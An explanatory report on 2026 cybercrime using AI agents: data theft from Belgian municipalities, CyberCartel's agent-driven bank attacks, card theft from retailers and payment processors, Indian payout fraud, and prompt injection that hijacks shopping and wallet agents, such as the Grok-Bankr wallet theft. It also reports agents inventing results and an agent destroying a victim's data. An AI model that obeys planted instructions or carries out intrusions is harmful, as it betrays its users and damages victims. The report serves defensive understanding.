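The municipal archives were the most serious known part of the theft. When SOCRadar first reported on them, it counted more than 13 Belgian municipalities. On 25 November, Secutec raised the number to 82, with a combined population of about 1.2 million. Three days later, Secutec estimated that the theft had affected more than 120, according to The Brussels Times' *Over 100 Belgian municipalities now exposed to cyberattack* (2026).

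The count rose because investigators had to go through the stolen folders one by one. They began with the data that was easiest to verify, and Secutec named a municipality only once it was certain. The operator had spent nine days giving orders to collect the files from all their targets. Secutec, with help from Belgium's national cybersecurity centre, took longer than that to identify whose records were in them.

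These municipalities had all given data to the same supplier, a software company whose products help run recycling parks, and none appears to have had its own network broken into. Secutec found that the supplier's server had inadequate access controls, did not encrypt the files and did not separate one municipality's data from another's. Of the 82 municipalities in the first list, 65 had their own folder on the server. The other 17 were involved only because they shared services with their neighbours through a joint body, so some residents' records had passed from the town hall that collected them to the joint body and then to the supplier.

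The stolen information included names, addresses, dates of birth, national register numbers, identity card numbers, bank account numbers and some vehicle number plates. Secutec also reported that passwords had been stolen from municipalities' configuration files and that at least one municipality's information had been sold. The Belgian security expert Eddy Willems thought it looked as though no passwords had been taken, but he may have meant residents' own passwords, which would reconcile the two accounts.

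*Biggest cyberattack in Flanders yet* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Belgium's cybersecurity centre considers this the biggest cyberattack in Flanders. Willems agreed about its visibility but was less sure about the damage, which depends on what criminals do with the data. A national register number stays the same for years, so someone could use these records long after news coverage ends. A message demanding a small fine is far more convincing if it contains the recipient's real address and number plate.

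### CyberCartel and Latin American banks

BabidiGhost appears to have been new to this kind of crime, but the hacking group CyberCartel has been attacking businesses in Latin America since at least 2012. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that in 2026 the group used agents based on commercial models, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceX's Grok, against more than 400 institutions, including banks and mobile payment apps.

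The agents stole passwords and customer data. They also got into individuals' bank accounts with little input from the criminals, going further than the agents in the other cases. Access to a bank account may lead directly to money, whereas a copied customer list is valuable only when somebody buys or uses it.

These findings come from Straiker, a young security company that gave its research to the news site The Information. Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that the group stole passwords and details from over 400 institutions, but the line beneath it mentions only attacks on more than 400. The number of successful thefts could be much lower. BabidiGhost's agent failed against about seventeen of every eighteen dashboards it tried, and the Chinese group broke into only a handful of its 30 targets. Until there is a count of confirmed victims, it is safer to treat CyberCartel's 400 as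 a number of targets.

Agents mainly made CyberCartel faster. Straiker's research indicates that the gang can now attack more businesses, and more quickly, than when people did the hacking. It already had more than a decade of experience in choosing Latin American victims. An established gang can presumably give an agent better orders than BabidiGhost did, and is more likely to know what to do with the results.

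### Other cases from 2026

In some operations, agents played a smaller part, and people or ordinary software did more of the work. *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (April 2026), by the intrusion investigators at The DFIR Report, describes an attacker who scanned millions of targets for one publicly known flaw and broke into more than 900 of them. Automated software exploited the flaw, scored the results and collected passwords, while Claude Code and a second agent program helped the attacker run and coordinate the campaign. The attacker then sorted through the victims, checked the stolen data and chose some victims to concentrate on. As with BabidiGhost, investigators learned about the operation from an exposed server.

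*CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (The Hacker News, October 2026) describes an attacker who used Claude Code to reach the administration pages of 429 websites. The attacker took more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations. A few of the systems an attacker enters may hold nearly all the data worth taking, so the number of break-ins is a poor guide to how much data was lost.

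Spain's case is the least documented. An organisation notified the country's data protection agency of a breach, and on 14 September the agency's president, Francisco Pérez Bes, announced it as the first in Spain to involve an AI agent. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, quotes Pérez Bes on the main stages. The agent scanned generic files and logged in, then searched the application for weaknesses on its own. It found some that let it alter personal data and access invoices.

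The alteration matters because a payment or letter may go to the wrong person if a record has been changed and nobody has noticed. Pérez Bes did not say what the agent had changed.

Pérez Bes said that the agent had served "as an instrument" for linking the phases of the attack. Muncaster takes this to mean that a person was using the agent, not that it had exceeded its owner's instructions. The agency had not yet investigated, and it did not name the attacker or the model. It is also unclear how the victim could tell that an agent was responsible. A company that sees only its own side of a break-in does not have the attacker's instructions, and a fast conventional program can look much like an agent.

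### Why old weaknesses still worked

ThreatRoundup reports that SOCRadar found no previously unknown software flaw in the evidence from BabidiGhost's second server. The same was true of the first server, where, according to Faisal, every successful break-in depended on an outdated program, a password left where others could read it, a weak password or an entry point that required no log-in.

When a software company fixes a flaw, it releases an update that each customer has to install. The release also alerts attackers to the flaw in the old version, and somebody usually soon publishes working code to exploit it. After that, an attacker only needs to find an owner who has not installed the update. The flaw that let BabidiGhost's agent into the insurer had been public since 2023. The flaws it apparently used for the 1,093 takeovers were newer, but the US government's cybersecurity agency had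 added one of them to its list of actively exploited flaws in August 2026, about two months before the attacks began.

An owner can miss an update because a former employee set the program up, or because nobody realises that outsiders can reach it. BabidiGhost's agent tried 19,979 dashboards and got into 1,093, with a recorded model bill of about $27. Doing this by hand would have been tedious, which used to give owners who missed updates some protection.

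Updates would not have protected the Flemish municipalities, because their supplier had guarded its server badly. Willems thinks the biggest mistake was the lack of a second log-in step, such as a code or a physical key. That is plausible, because ThreatRoundup reports that 11 of the agent's password-guessing programs failed at a target that required one.

Agents can also find weaknesses that are not on any list of known flaws. The Chinese group had Claude look for flaws in its targets' systems and write new code to exploit them. The agent in Spain searched for openings once it had logged in. Such attacks may be more common than the published cases suggest. Much of what is known about criminals' agents comes from attackers who left their servers open to the internet, and an attacker who has found a valuable new flaw has good reason to be more careful.

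## Stealing payment cards and moving money

To turn a stolen card number into money, a thief has to get a shop to accept the card and the issuing bank to approve the charge, or sell the number to someone who will try. Until then, the bank can make the number worthless by cancelling the card. A criminal who can make a lender's software send a payment skips these steps. The money leaves at once, and the victim has to trace it through other people's accounts to get it back.

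In autumn 2026, criminals used AI agents both to steal payment card numbers and to move money. Two security companies found servers holding stolen card numbers, one from attacks on online retailers and the other from attacks on payment processors. In the same months, Indian government agencies warned that attackers were using AI to transfer money to themselves from the systems of banks, lenders and payment firms. There is much better evidence of what the agents did in the card thefts, but only the Indian warnings describe money being moved.

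### Online retailers and 600,000 cards

The security company Gambit made the attacks on retailers public in September. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs them from the server where the operator prepared attacks and stored the results. The campaign had begun by July and was still running when Gambit published its findings.

Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". The 600,000 card records, all unexpired, came from just two companies. The attackers also put card-copying code on the websites of five. Sela reports only that they gained some level of access to several large businesses, including a major US airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company. About 488,000 of the cards belonged to Americans, according to *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані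 понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian technology news site InternetUA.

The operator used three freely available harnesses. The operator started and steered attacks from the first. The second was a penetration-testing agent that looked for weaknesses. In nine days at the end of August, it ran 146 scans of 138 systems, and it did 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours by running more than three scans at once on average. The third took a target and a goal, then worked for hours until it reached the goal, ran out of time or was stopped by the operator. It chose its next steps as it went, and its methods mostly differed from one victim to the next. When it got in, it usually took less than a day and often only a few hours.

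The operator typed 1,951 prompts in Chinese, only a few for each target. BabidiGhost typed nearly as many in nine days. Most of the operator's prompts were short instructions to start an attack, take a general next step or use the access the agent had gained. Some dealt with the card-copying code and removing traces afterwards. A person therefore still made decisions at the points that mattered most for making money and avoiding detection, while the agents did nearly all of the breaking in.

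The operator's standing instructions included procedures that could delete a company's data, and Sela reports that an agent's clean-up routine destroyed one victim's data. The operator had nothing obvious to gain from this. A retailer that loses its data this way has to rebuild its records as well as warn its customers.

Gambit used three kinds of evidence: stolen data and attack software on the server, card-copying code visible on live websites, and the agents' own logs and reports. It accepted some of the agents' claims without independently confirming them, because the claims it could check had proved accurate. The count of stolen cards is therefore probably more reliable than the count of 27 companies. Gambit believes the campaign was larger than it could establish, and the operator had deleted the files of 57 of the 105 attack projects before Gambit could examine them. SOCRadar was stricter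 about the agent's claims in the BabidiGhost case, where it had caught the agent inventing a result.

### Card-copying code at the checkout

The code that the attackers put on shop websites is called a skimmer, after the devices that criminals fit to cash machines. It runs unseen on the payment page and copies the card details as the customer types them. The payment still goes through, so neither the customer nor the shop has any reason to suspect a theft.

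A thief who copies a database gets only the cards stored in it at the time, while a skimmer collects card details from each new customer until somebody removes it. A skimmer can also capture the security code, the three or four digits printed on the card. Payment companies should not keep this code once the bank has authorised a payment, so a stolen database may not contain any codes, which makes its card numbers harder to use.

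The number of shops the skimmers reached is unclear. Sela counted five companies. Three days later, InternetUA reported 19 confirmed websites and more than 100 others linked to the campaign. Both may be right, since one company can run several websites and the higher number may include victims from July and August. The 600,000 cards came from only two companies, so that total may leave out any cards the skimmers collected elsewhere.

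Gambit notified many of the victims. It also worked with Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation to shut down the operator's servers, but according to Cloudflare, the operator kept setting up new ones.

### Eight organisations and 737,793 cards

Several companies may handle an online payment between the shop and the customer's bank. A payment gateway passes on the card details, an aggregator handles payments for many shops, and an orchestration platform chooses which processor receives each payment. Any of them may hold card numbers from many shops, so breaking into one can be worth more than breaking into dozens of shops.

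ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that the operator whose server SOCRadar found in November first screened 188 shop websites in riskier lines of business to find out which payment companies received their customers' full card details. These payment companies' typical customers include online pharmacies, betting sites and sellers of food supplements.

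Between 17 and 25 November, a penetration-testing agent examined 26 payment companies and affiliate networks, which pay websites for sending customers to shops. It found 105 weaknesses and rated three as critical and 13 as high severity. Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) says that the agent worked from a single prompt, but this applies only to the search for weaknesses. Other agents, running on a second attack program, then went after the most promising targets. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that these agents copied out the card data.

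Eight organisations were compromised in all. The card numbers came from a British payment gateway, a Spanish payment orchestration platform and an aggregator that serves the Russian market. The other five were a Portuguese gateway, a Polish cryptocurrency payment processor, a Vietnamese affiliate network, a British online pharmacy and a payment portal for a network of pharmacies. SOCRadar notified the victims but has not named them publicly. The stolen records, just over four million in total, also included personal data.

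Much of the operation failed. Most of the payment companies the agent examined stayed secure. The operator also generated about 129.6 million username and password combinations for payment and betting sites, but the surviving logs contain no successful log-ins from them. The successful break-ins depended on avoidable mistakes, as in BabidiGhost's case. Ubergizmo mentions weak database passwords and log-in details left in public code.

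The operators behind the September and November thefts used the same two attack programs, one to find weaknesses and the other to exploit them. They could conceivably be the same person, but anyone can download those programs, so the overlap is weak evidence. SOCRadar has not connected the November server to any known group and has low confidence about who ran it.

The intruder stole these card details without entering the banks' systems. In Britain, Barclays customers had the most unexpired cards stolen together with their security codes (4,217), and customers of HSBC, Lloyds, Monzo, Revolut and NatWest also lost card details. Many of the stolen cards were issued by the Spanish banks BBVA, CaixaBank and Santander, though fewer of those had codes. People give their card number to every online shop they buy from, and the shop passes it to payment companies that most customers have never heard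 of, so someone may need a new card even if they have never had a problem with their bank or the shop.

### Why a stolen number is not yet a usable card

Many of the 737,793 different card numbers are of little use to a thief. Only 400,250 of the cards (54%) had not expired, and 184,965 (25%) came with a security code. At most 184,965 cards were therefore both unexpired and complete.

Even that number is an upper limit on how many of the cards still worked. SOCRadar checked the expiry dates and ran the Luhn check, which tests whether the last digit of a card number matches the one calculated from the other digits. The check is designed to catch typing mistakes, so a random string of digits passes one time in ten, and the number of a cancelled card still passes. To find out which cards still worked, SOCRadar would have had to attempt payments with them, as criminals do when they test cards.

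The thief then has to get past the bank's checks. In Europe, where banks issued most of the stolen cards, many online payments require the cardholder to enter a one-time code or confirm the purchase in an app. Banks also block payments that look unusual for the cardholder. These checks can work even against thousands of stolen cards, as they mostly did at Taiwan's high-speed railway.

Security companies also warn banks about stolen cards, and a bank that learns of a theft early enough can replace them. Recorded Future says it identifies 75% of compromised cards before any fraud takes place, but it sells this service to banks, and the figure leaves out cards it never sees. SOCRadar offered details of the November haul to the affected banks so that they could replace the cards.

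The security company Outpost24 argues in *Carding ecosystem* that the traditional trade in stolen cards is shrinking because of better defences at banks and card networks, pressure from the police, and card criminals' habit of cheating one another. It also says that some established card criminals have begun to experiment with AI agents.

Recorded Future, by contrast, found that the threat from stolen cards rose in 2025, partly because criminals had become good at stealing one-time codes, often by deceiving the cardholder. This makes the personal data in the November haul more worrying, because a caller who already knows a person's name, bank and card number is much more likely to persuade them to read out a code.

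The November operator probably planned to sell the stolen cards, since they were already in the eight-column layout that illegal card shops use. SOCRadar had not seen them for sale by the end of the month. How much money either card thief made, if any, is unknown.

### The Indian campaign

In October and November, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) and the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) described attacks that ended in payments. CERT-In calls the campaign Crafty Falcon.

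CERT-In first warned about the campaign on 9 October and updated its warning in early November. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026), the targets included digital lenders, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and non-banking financial companies. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) adds banks to the list and says the campaign had escalated significantly since the first warning.

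IANS also names three lenders that suffered cyberattacks in October: State Bank of India (the country's largest bank), AU Small Finance Bank and the microlender Spandana Sphoorty. It does not attribute the attacks to Crafty Falcon or say that any of the three lost money. *Deccan Chronicle* calls the attackers a gang in its headline, but Crafty Falcon is CERT-In's name for a series of attacks, and several unconnected groups could be using the same methods.

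CERT-In continued to receive reports of successful break-ins from firms that had taken corrective measures after the October warning. In several cases, attackers returned to a firm that had not fully fixed the weaknesses it knew about. A lender may fix the weakness that an intruder used but overlook another, or fail to change a stolen password. Returning takes little effort because the attacker already knows how the firm's systems are arranged.

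The attackers increasingly chose weekends and holidays, when fewer people are watching. India's payment systems keep running on those days, so a fraudulent transfer may go through hours before anyone with the authority to stop it sees it.

### Misusing automated payout systems

The agencies reported two ways of getting a firm to pay the wrong person. The October warning covered payout systems and the APIs that connect them to banks.

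A company that lends through a phone app may pay out loans without any employee handling the payment. Its software checks each application and, if the loan is approved, instructs a bank through an API to pay the customer. The bank checks that the instruction comes from the lender's system. An intruder who has taken control of that system, or stolen the credentials it uses to send instructions, can therefore send the bank payment orders that look valid.

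The attackers got in through outdated software and badly configured servers, and possibly through customer complaint pages, according to a joint advisory from the two agencies summarised in *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* (Ranjan, 2026). Once inside, they targeted the systems that pay money out. IANS adds that some of the fraudulent payments began with altered mobile apps or with unauthorised instructions sent directly to an API.

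Before attempting a large transfer, the attackers made small payments to test the system. This resembles card testing, but a successful test at a lender is worth far more, because a working connection to its payout system may give access to the money it uses for all its loans rather than to one person's credit.

The joint advisory reports "multi-crore unauthorised transactions" in individual cases. A crore is ten million rupees, so the phrase means at least 20 million rupees, or roughly $200,000, from a single victim. The agencies did not give a total for the campaign or the number of successful thefts, so it is unclear whether Crafty Falcon was a serious problem for a few firms or for the whole industry.

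### Altering the records behind a payment

Later in November, CERT-In described a different method. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) reports that attackers were increasingly changing business records or payment approvals. The firm's normal payment process then sends the money to the wrong place.

Suppose a company owes a supplier 500,000 rupees for office furniture. The order is real, the amount is right and a manager has approved the payment. If somebody has replaced the supplier's bank account number in the company's records, the company's own software will send the next scheduled payment to the thief through the usual channel. An attacker could also mark a false invoice as approved without changing any account numbers.

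An attacker who misuses a payout system issues fraudulent payment instructions, so a security team can look for instructions with no matching loan or invoice. This check fails if the attacker changes the records instead, because the payment instruction is then genuine and matches the falsified records. The company might notice nothing until the furniture supplier asks why it has not been paid. CERT-In therefore considers such payments difficult to detect immediately.

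Altering records also lets attackers target more organisations. A payout API is most valuable at a firm whose main business is sending money, but almost any sizeable organisation keeps a list of suppliers and their bank accounts. CERT-In had found unauthorised payments at technology companies that support government payment processes, and at platforms that pay vendors or business partners. Attackers may also have changed methods because lenders began to guard their APIs more closely after the October warning.

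### Where the money went

According to Ranjan, the stolen money went to mule accounts at various banks and was very quickly withdrawn as cash or transferred again. The thieves used two of India's ordinary payment systems: the Immediate Payment Service, which moves money between banks within seconds at any hour, and National Electronic Funds Transfer, which settles payments in half-hourly batches. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026) gives the same account.

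A bank can freeze money that is still in an account. If the thief has already split it among accounts at five other banks, the victim needs help from all five, and some of the money may have been moved again by the time they respond. Cash withdrawals end the electronic trail. The first hours after a theft are therefore very important, and on a holiday weekend they can pass before anyone acts.

The attackers then deleted transaction records from the victim's systems, which the agencies say made it harder to investigate the thefts and recover the money. The payments should still be traceable, because the banks that received the money keep their own records. But the victim has to discover that something is missing before it can ask those banks for help.

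According to the joint advisory, agents let the attackers work at "machine speed", which leaves firms much less time to detect and stop a fraudulent payment. There is no measurement of this from India, and the best available comparison is the campaign against online retailers, in which the agents usually needed less than a day to break in. A firm that reviews unusual activity every few days would have found out too late to stop most of those break-ins, which came before any money moved.

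### How much agents did in the Indian thefts

CERT-In found that the attackers used publicly available AI security-testing platforms. These platforms wrote attack programs for each target, changed their malicious software according to how the victim's systems responded, and carried out large parts of an attack with "minimal human intervention". I4C went further in its part of the joint advisory, saying that criminals were using AI agents to get into financial systems, take money through payment interfaces and erase the evidence.

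I4C was more cautious a month later. The New Indian Express' *AI agents raise alarm over country's banking security* (2026), published on 7 December, quotes an alert in which the agency says attackers "may be able to" make large numbers of unauthorised payments within seconds. The two statements could both be true, since agents may have helped with individual thefts in the autumn without yet causing the mass fraud that I4C fears. Reports that agents can empty accounts in seconds describe a danger, so the November advisory is better evidence of what had already happened.

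Neither agency attributes the mule accounts to AI agents. Someone had to open those accounts, or recruit people who already had them, and someone had to collect the cash. People presumably also chose which firms to attack and noticed that weekends were a good time, although they could have delegated some of that to software.

CERT-In and I4C were working from attacks on Indian firms, so, as in the Spanish case, it is hard to tell whether an agent or a fast conventional program carried them out. Gambit and SOCRadar, by contrast, could read the operators' files, including the agents' logs, and Gambit could also read the human prompts.

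At the end of November, Ghana's central bank blamed "agent swarm" attacks, in which several agents divide up an intrusion, for disrupting banking apps and the phone menus that many Ghanaians use to reach their accounts, according to *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) reports that the bank temporarily restricted mobile-money and bank transactions to protect customers' funds, but neither source reports any theft.

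In India, agents probably helped most before the payment, by adapting the break-in to each lender's systems. Once an intruder controls a payout system, a simple script can send a thousand instructions as fast as an agent can. Agents may be more useful at the payment stage when the theft involves altering records, because each company records suppliers and approves payments in its own way, and the attacker has to understand that process well enough to make a false entry look real.

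## When a user's own agent is turned against them

The thieves in the cases so far had to break in before they could take anything. An attacker who hijacks a user's agent by prompt injection may be able to use whatever the user has already given the agent access to, such as an inbox and a saved card.

Researchers have repeatedly turned agents against their users in tests, and attackers have begun to try it on the open web. Confirmed losses are rare. The best-documented one involved a chatbot's cryptocurrency wallet rather than a consumer's bank card.

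### Why prompt injection works

The harness gives the model one running text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier actions and the tools' output. Markers show where each part begins and who supplied it, and the model learns in training to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But this is only a tendency, and nothing in the software prevents a sentence on the page from affecting what the model does next.

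Database programmers once had a similar problem, because an attacker could type a command into a form that expected a name. They largely solved it by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the data it reads through the same channel.

Many web pages contain instructions that a useful agent should follow, such as entering a postcode to see delivery dates, so developers can't train a model to ignore every instruction in outside text. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's task, and an attacker can write one that appears to serve it.

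Anyone who sends a bank transfer can write a description that appears on the recipient's statement. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, explain how their security company, Blue41, used this to test the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent €0.02 with instructions in the description. When the recipient asked the assistant for recent transactions, it read the description and could then present a convincing fraudulent message inside the bank's own app. Blue41 then helped the bank secure the assistant.

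Warning a model about planted instructions does not reliably prevent it from following them. The security company Reco tested a customer-records assistant that ran on Anthropic's Fable, from one of the strongest model families available. The developer had told the model to treat the contents of records as data and never to follow instructions in them. The model still followed an instruction planted in a sales record and searched for information about a company unrelated to the task.

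### The conditions for theft

An injected instruction does little harm if the agent can't carry it out. An agent can leak private data when three conditions hold together:

- It has access to private data, such as a mailbox or customer records.
- It reads content that outsiders can write, such as web pages or incoming emails.
- It has a way to send data out.

The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An assistant that can read and reply to a person's email meets all three conditions. Removing any one of them prevents the leak, but a way to send data out can be hard to recognise. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions against written rules, includes a test in which an agent sends a $0 payment with the account holder's data in the reference line.

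Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, met all three conditions in 2025. Researchers found that an attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee, and that the assistant might later read them while answering an unrelated question and leak internal information. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents with agents, cites a study by Reddy and Gujral that calls this the first real-world case of its kind in a working product, although the attack was a demonstration.

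To make a fraudulent payment for an attacker, the agent also needs authority to spend. An agent with a browser and a card can lose its owner's money even if it can't read the owner's email, because the attacker takes the money through the payment itself.

### Shopping agents and fake stores

In August 2025 the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart website and told Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, to buy an Apple Watch. According to *Your AI browser could be falling for online scams* (Gülen, 2025), Comet found the watch and put it in the basket. In some runs it completed the purchase, giving the fake shop the user's saved address and card details. In others it detected signs of a problem and stopped. Gülen does not say how many runs there were, so the test shows that an agent could be tricked into buying from a fake shop but not how often this happens.

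Guardio also sent a fake bank email. Comet treated it as a task for the user, opened the link and prompted the user to log in on the fraudulent page. The user never saw the sender's suspicious address, which might have given the scam away.

The fake shop and the fake email were ordinary scams with no hidden instructions, so a defence aimed only at prompt injection would have missed both. In another test, Guardio hid instructions in a page that imitated a CAPTCHA. Comet followed them and clicked a button that downloaded a harmless file.

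Models have since become better at spending money, but unevenly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), a study from the company BlockRun, tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three passed 79 tasks without a payment or budget error. Nine fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price accounted for 79% of these scams. A human shopper would recognise both tricks, and a seller can try them without hiding any text.

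### Payment instructions hidden in web pages

To find out whether attackers were using prompt injection outside the laboratory, Google searched a public archive of monthly web snapshots, each covering two to three billion pages. The company looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had a model judge the intent behind each match, and checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, or instructions meant to keep AI systems away from a site. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments.

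Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious cases rose by 32%. The archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a log-in, so Google may have missed more serious attempts there. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of such attacks in the same week as Google. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, has also observed them on live websites. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

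Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the clearest attempts to obtain money. The security company found a website that posed as documentation for programming software. An agent that visited it while trying to fix a coding problem would read hidden instructions to buy a $3 licence by card or cryptocurrency. The key it received would be worthless. The site also asked human visitors for the money. Zscaler connected the site to an account with ten code repositories, all linked to similar websites.

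Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and sent it to the site in an isolated test environment. The company tried 26 models, and four paid: two Llama models from Meta and two Gemini models from Google.

There is no known victim. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but never the small amount that the website requested, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Card payments would not show up in that wallet, so some agents may have paid without anyone noticing. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says that Zscaler's findings included financial losses, but Zscaler's own report does not identify any.

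Another website in Zscaler's report imitated a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings and contained hidden text meant to make AI systems recommend it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the researchers also supplied the real site. One model accepted it when it appeared among other web sources without the real site, and another accepted it when it was the only source. An agent that already has a shop's correct address is probably much harder to fool than one that has to find the address itself.

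### A theft from a chatbot's wallet

In May 2026 an attacker took money through prompt injection of Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. A separate service, Bankr, lets people send cryptocurrency by posting instructions on X, and automatically creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it. Grok's account therefore had a wallet, although nobody at xAI, Grok's developer, administered it.

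The attacker gave the wallet a membership token that switched on Bankr's full transfer functions, then asked Grok to translate a coded message and pass it on. The decoded message was an order to transfer three billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Bankr treated the order as coming from the wallet's owner and made the transfer.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the value near $174,000 at the time. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says about 80% of the money came back. A group representing DRB holders says the attacker offered to return the money only after they had obtained his personal details, and the remaining 20% was still in dispute.

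A fixed rule would have prevented this theft. An earlier version of Bankr ignored replies from Grok, to stop text injected into one model from becoming an order to another. Bankr's developers dropped the rule when they rewrote the software, and added a stricter one after the theft.

Cryptocurrency may be overrepresented among known cases because anyone can look up a transfer on a public ledger. If an agent pays a false £20 charge by card, only the cardholder, the seller and the companies that process the payment can see it.

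Agents can also give money away without being hijacked. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists a news report about an OpenAI employee's agent that sent $442,000 to a beggar by accident.

### Minimum permissions

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle for no more than £40 and have it delivered to their home. While looking for a discount code, the agent opens a page where an attacker has hidden instructions to add a gift card for a stranger to the order. Unit 42 uses a similar hypothetical fraud to illustrate the risk for retailers. Different defences can stop such an attack at different points in the purchase.

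The user or the agent's developer decides which tools and data the agent gets before it starts searching. An agent buying a kettle needs a browser, a delivery address and a way to pay. If it can't open the user's mailbox, an instruction on a discount page can't make it forward the user's emails.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found that this protection depends on something other than the model to enforce it. Uchibeke's company, APort, had offered prizes to people who could talk a simulated bank's AI agent into making forbidden payments. Uchibeke replayed the contest's 4,371 attacks against 14 models, with and without a fixed check between the model and the payment tool.

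In one set of tests, the agent had no permission to pay anyone, but its prompt told it to try. Without the check, 5,362 of 22,320 runs included a successful payment, although most of these payments went to the bank's own mailboxes rather than to an attacker. With the check, none of the 20,109 runs included a successful payment.

Restricting an agent's access also limits what it can do. The train-booking agent described at the start found the user's passport number in their mailbox. Without access to the mailbox, it would have to stop and ask the user for the number.

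### Training and filters

When the agent reads the discount page, a well-trained model should ignore the gift card, which has nothing to do with the kettle, and carry on shopping. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with the previous version of Opus.

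Even with zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. But real attacks are not a random sample, because attackers choose their methods after studying the defence.

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. In Anthropic's figures from February, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on a model that operates a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The 78.6% figure therefore suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

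Newer models can also be deceived. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude model, Haiku, operated a cryptocurrency wallet. Six of the ten tasks contained an injection. Both models ignored a forged invoice and a fake trading pool, but both followed fake documentation that told them to deposit money with a fraudulent service. The agents knew they were in a test environment, which may have made them more careful than usual.

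In one of these tasks, the agent had to exchange one cryptocurrency for another, and an injected instruction demanded an additional fee. Opus made the exchange without paying the fee, whereas Haiku refused the whole task. Haiku's refusal would have protected its owner from the fraud but left the owner to make the exchange. An agent that abandons a purchase whenever a page looks suspicious has the same drawback.

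Filters are separate programs that check what the agent reads or is about to do. Two other injections in the same tests worked on Haiku, and its output described trying to follow them, but a safety filter blocked its actions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft also marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as untrusted.

For its browser extension, Anthropic combined training with improved filters and tested them against an automated attacker that tried many known methods. PYMNTS reports an attack success rate of 1%, which it says is still a meaningful risk. Willison goes further and argues that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs only one that works. That argument is persuasive when a single theft would justify thousands of attempts, as it might with a company's customer database.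 It is less persuasive for a website that asks each agent for $3, since a filter that stopped 99 of every 100 payments might leave too little money to make the scam worthwhile.

Filters also block harmless pages by mistake. When Google first searched the web for prompt injections, most of the matches were research papers and articles about them. A filter that blocked every such page would leave an agent unable to help someone studying security, though it would rarely affect an agent shopping for kettles.

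Training and filters need constant revision. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July, all by exploiting the same underlying weakness. The targets included Anthropic's browser extension. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, written for Google's security team in April, Gavish (2026) said that developers cannot solve the problem once and move on.

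### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Some agents are designed so that outside text can't determine their actions, even when it fools a model. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. For the kettle, the plan might be to collect prices, look for a discount code, and buy one kettle for up to £40. A second model with no tools reads the web pages and returns only the information the plan requires, such as a price or a code.

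The hidden instructions reach only the second model, which can't add anything to the basket. They could still make it report a false price or recommend a poor kettle, so the design protects the sequence of actions better than the quality of the choice.

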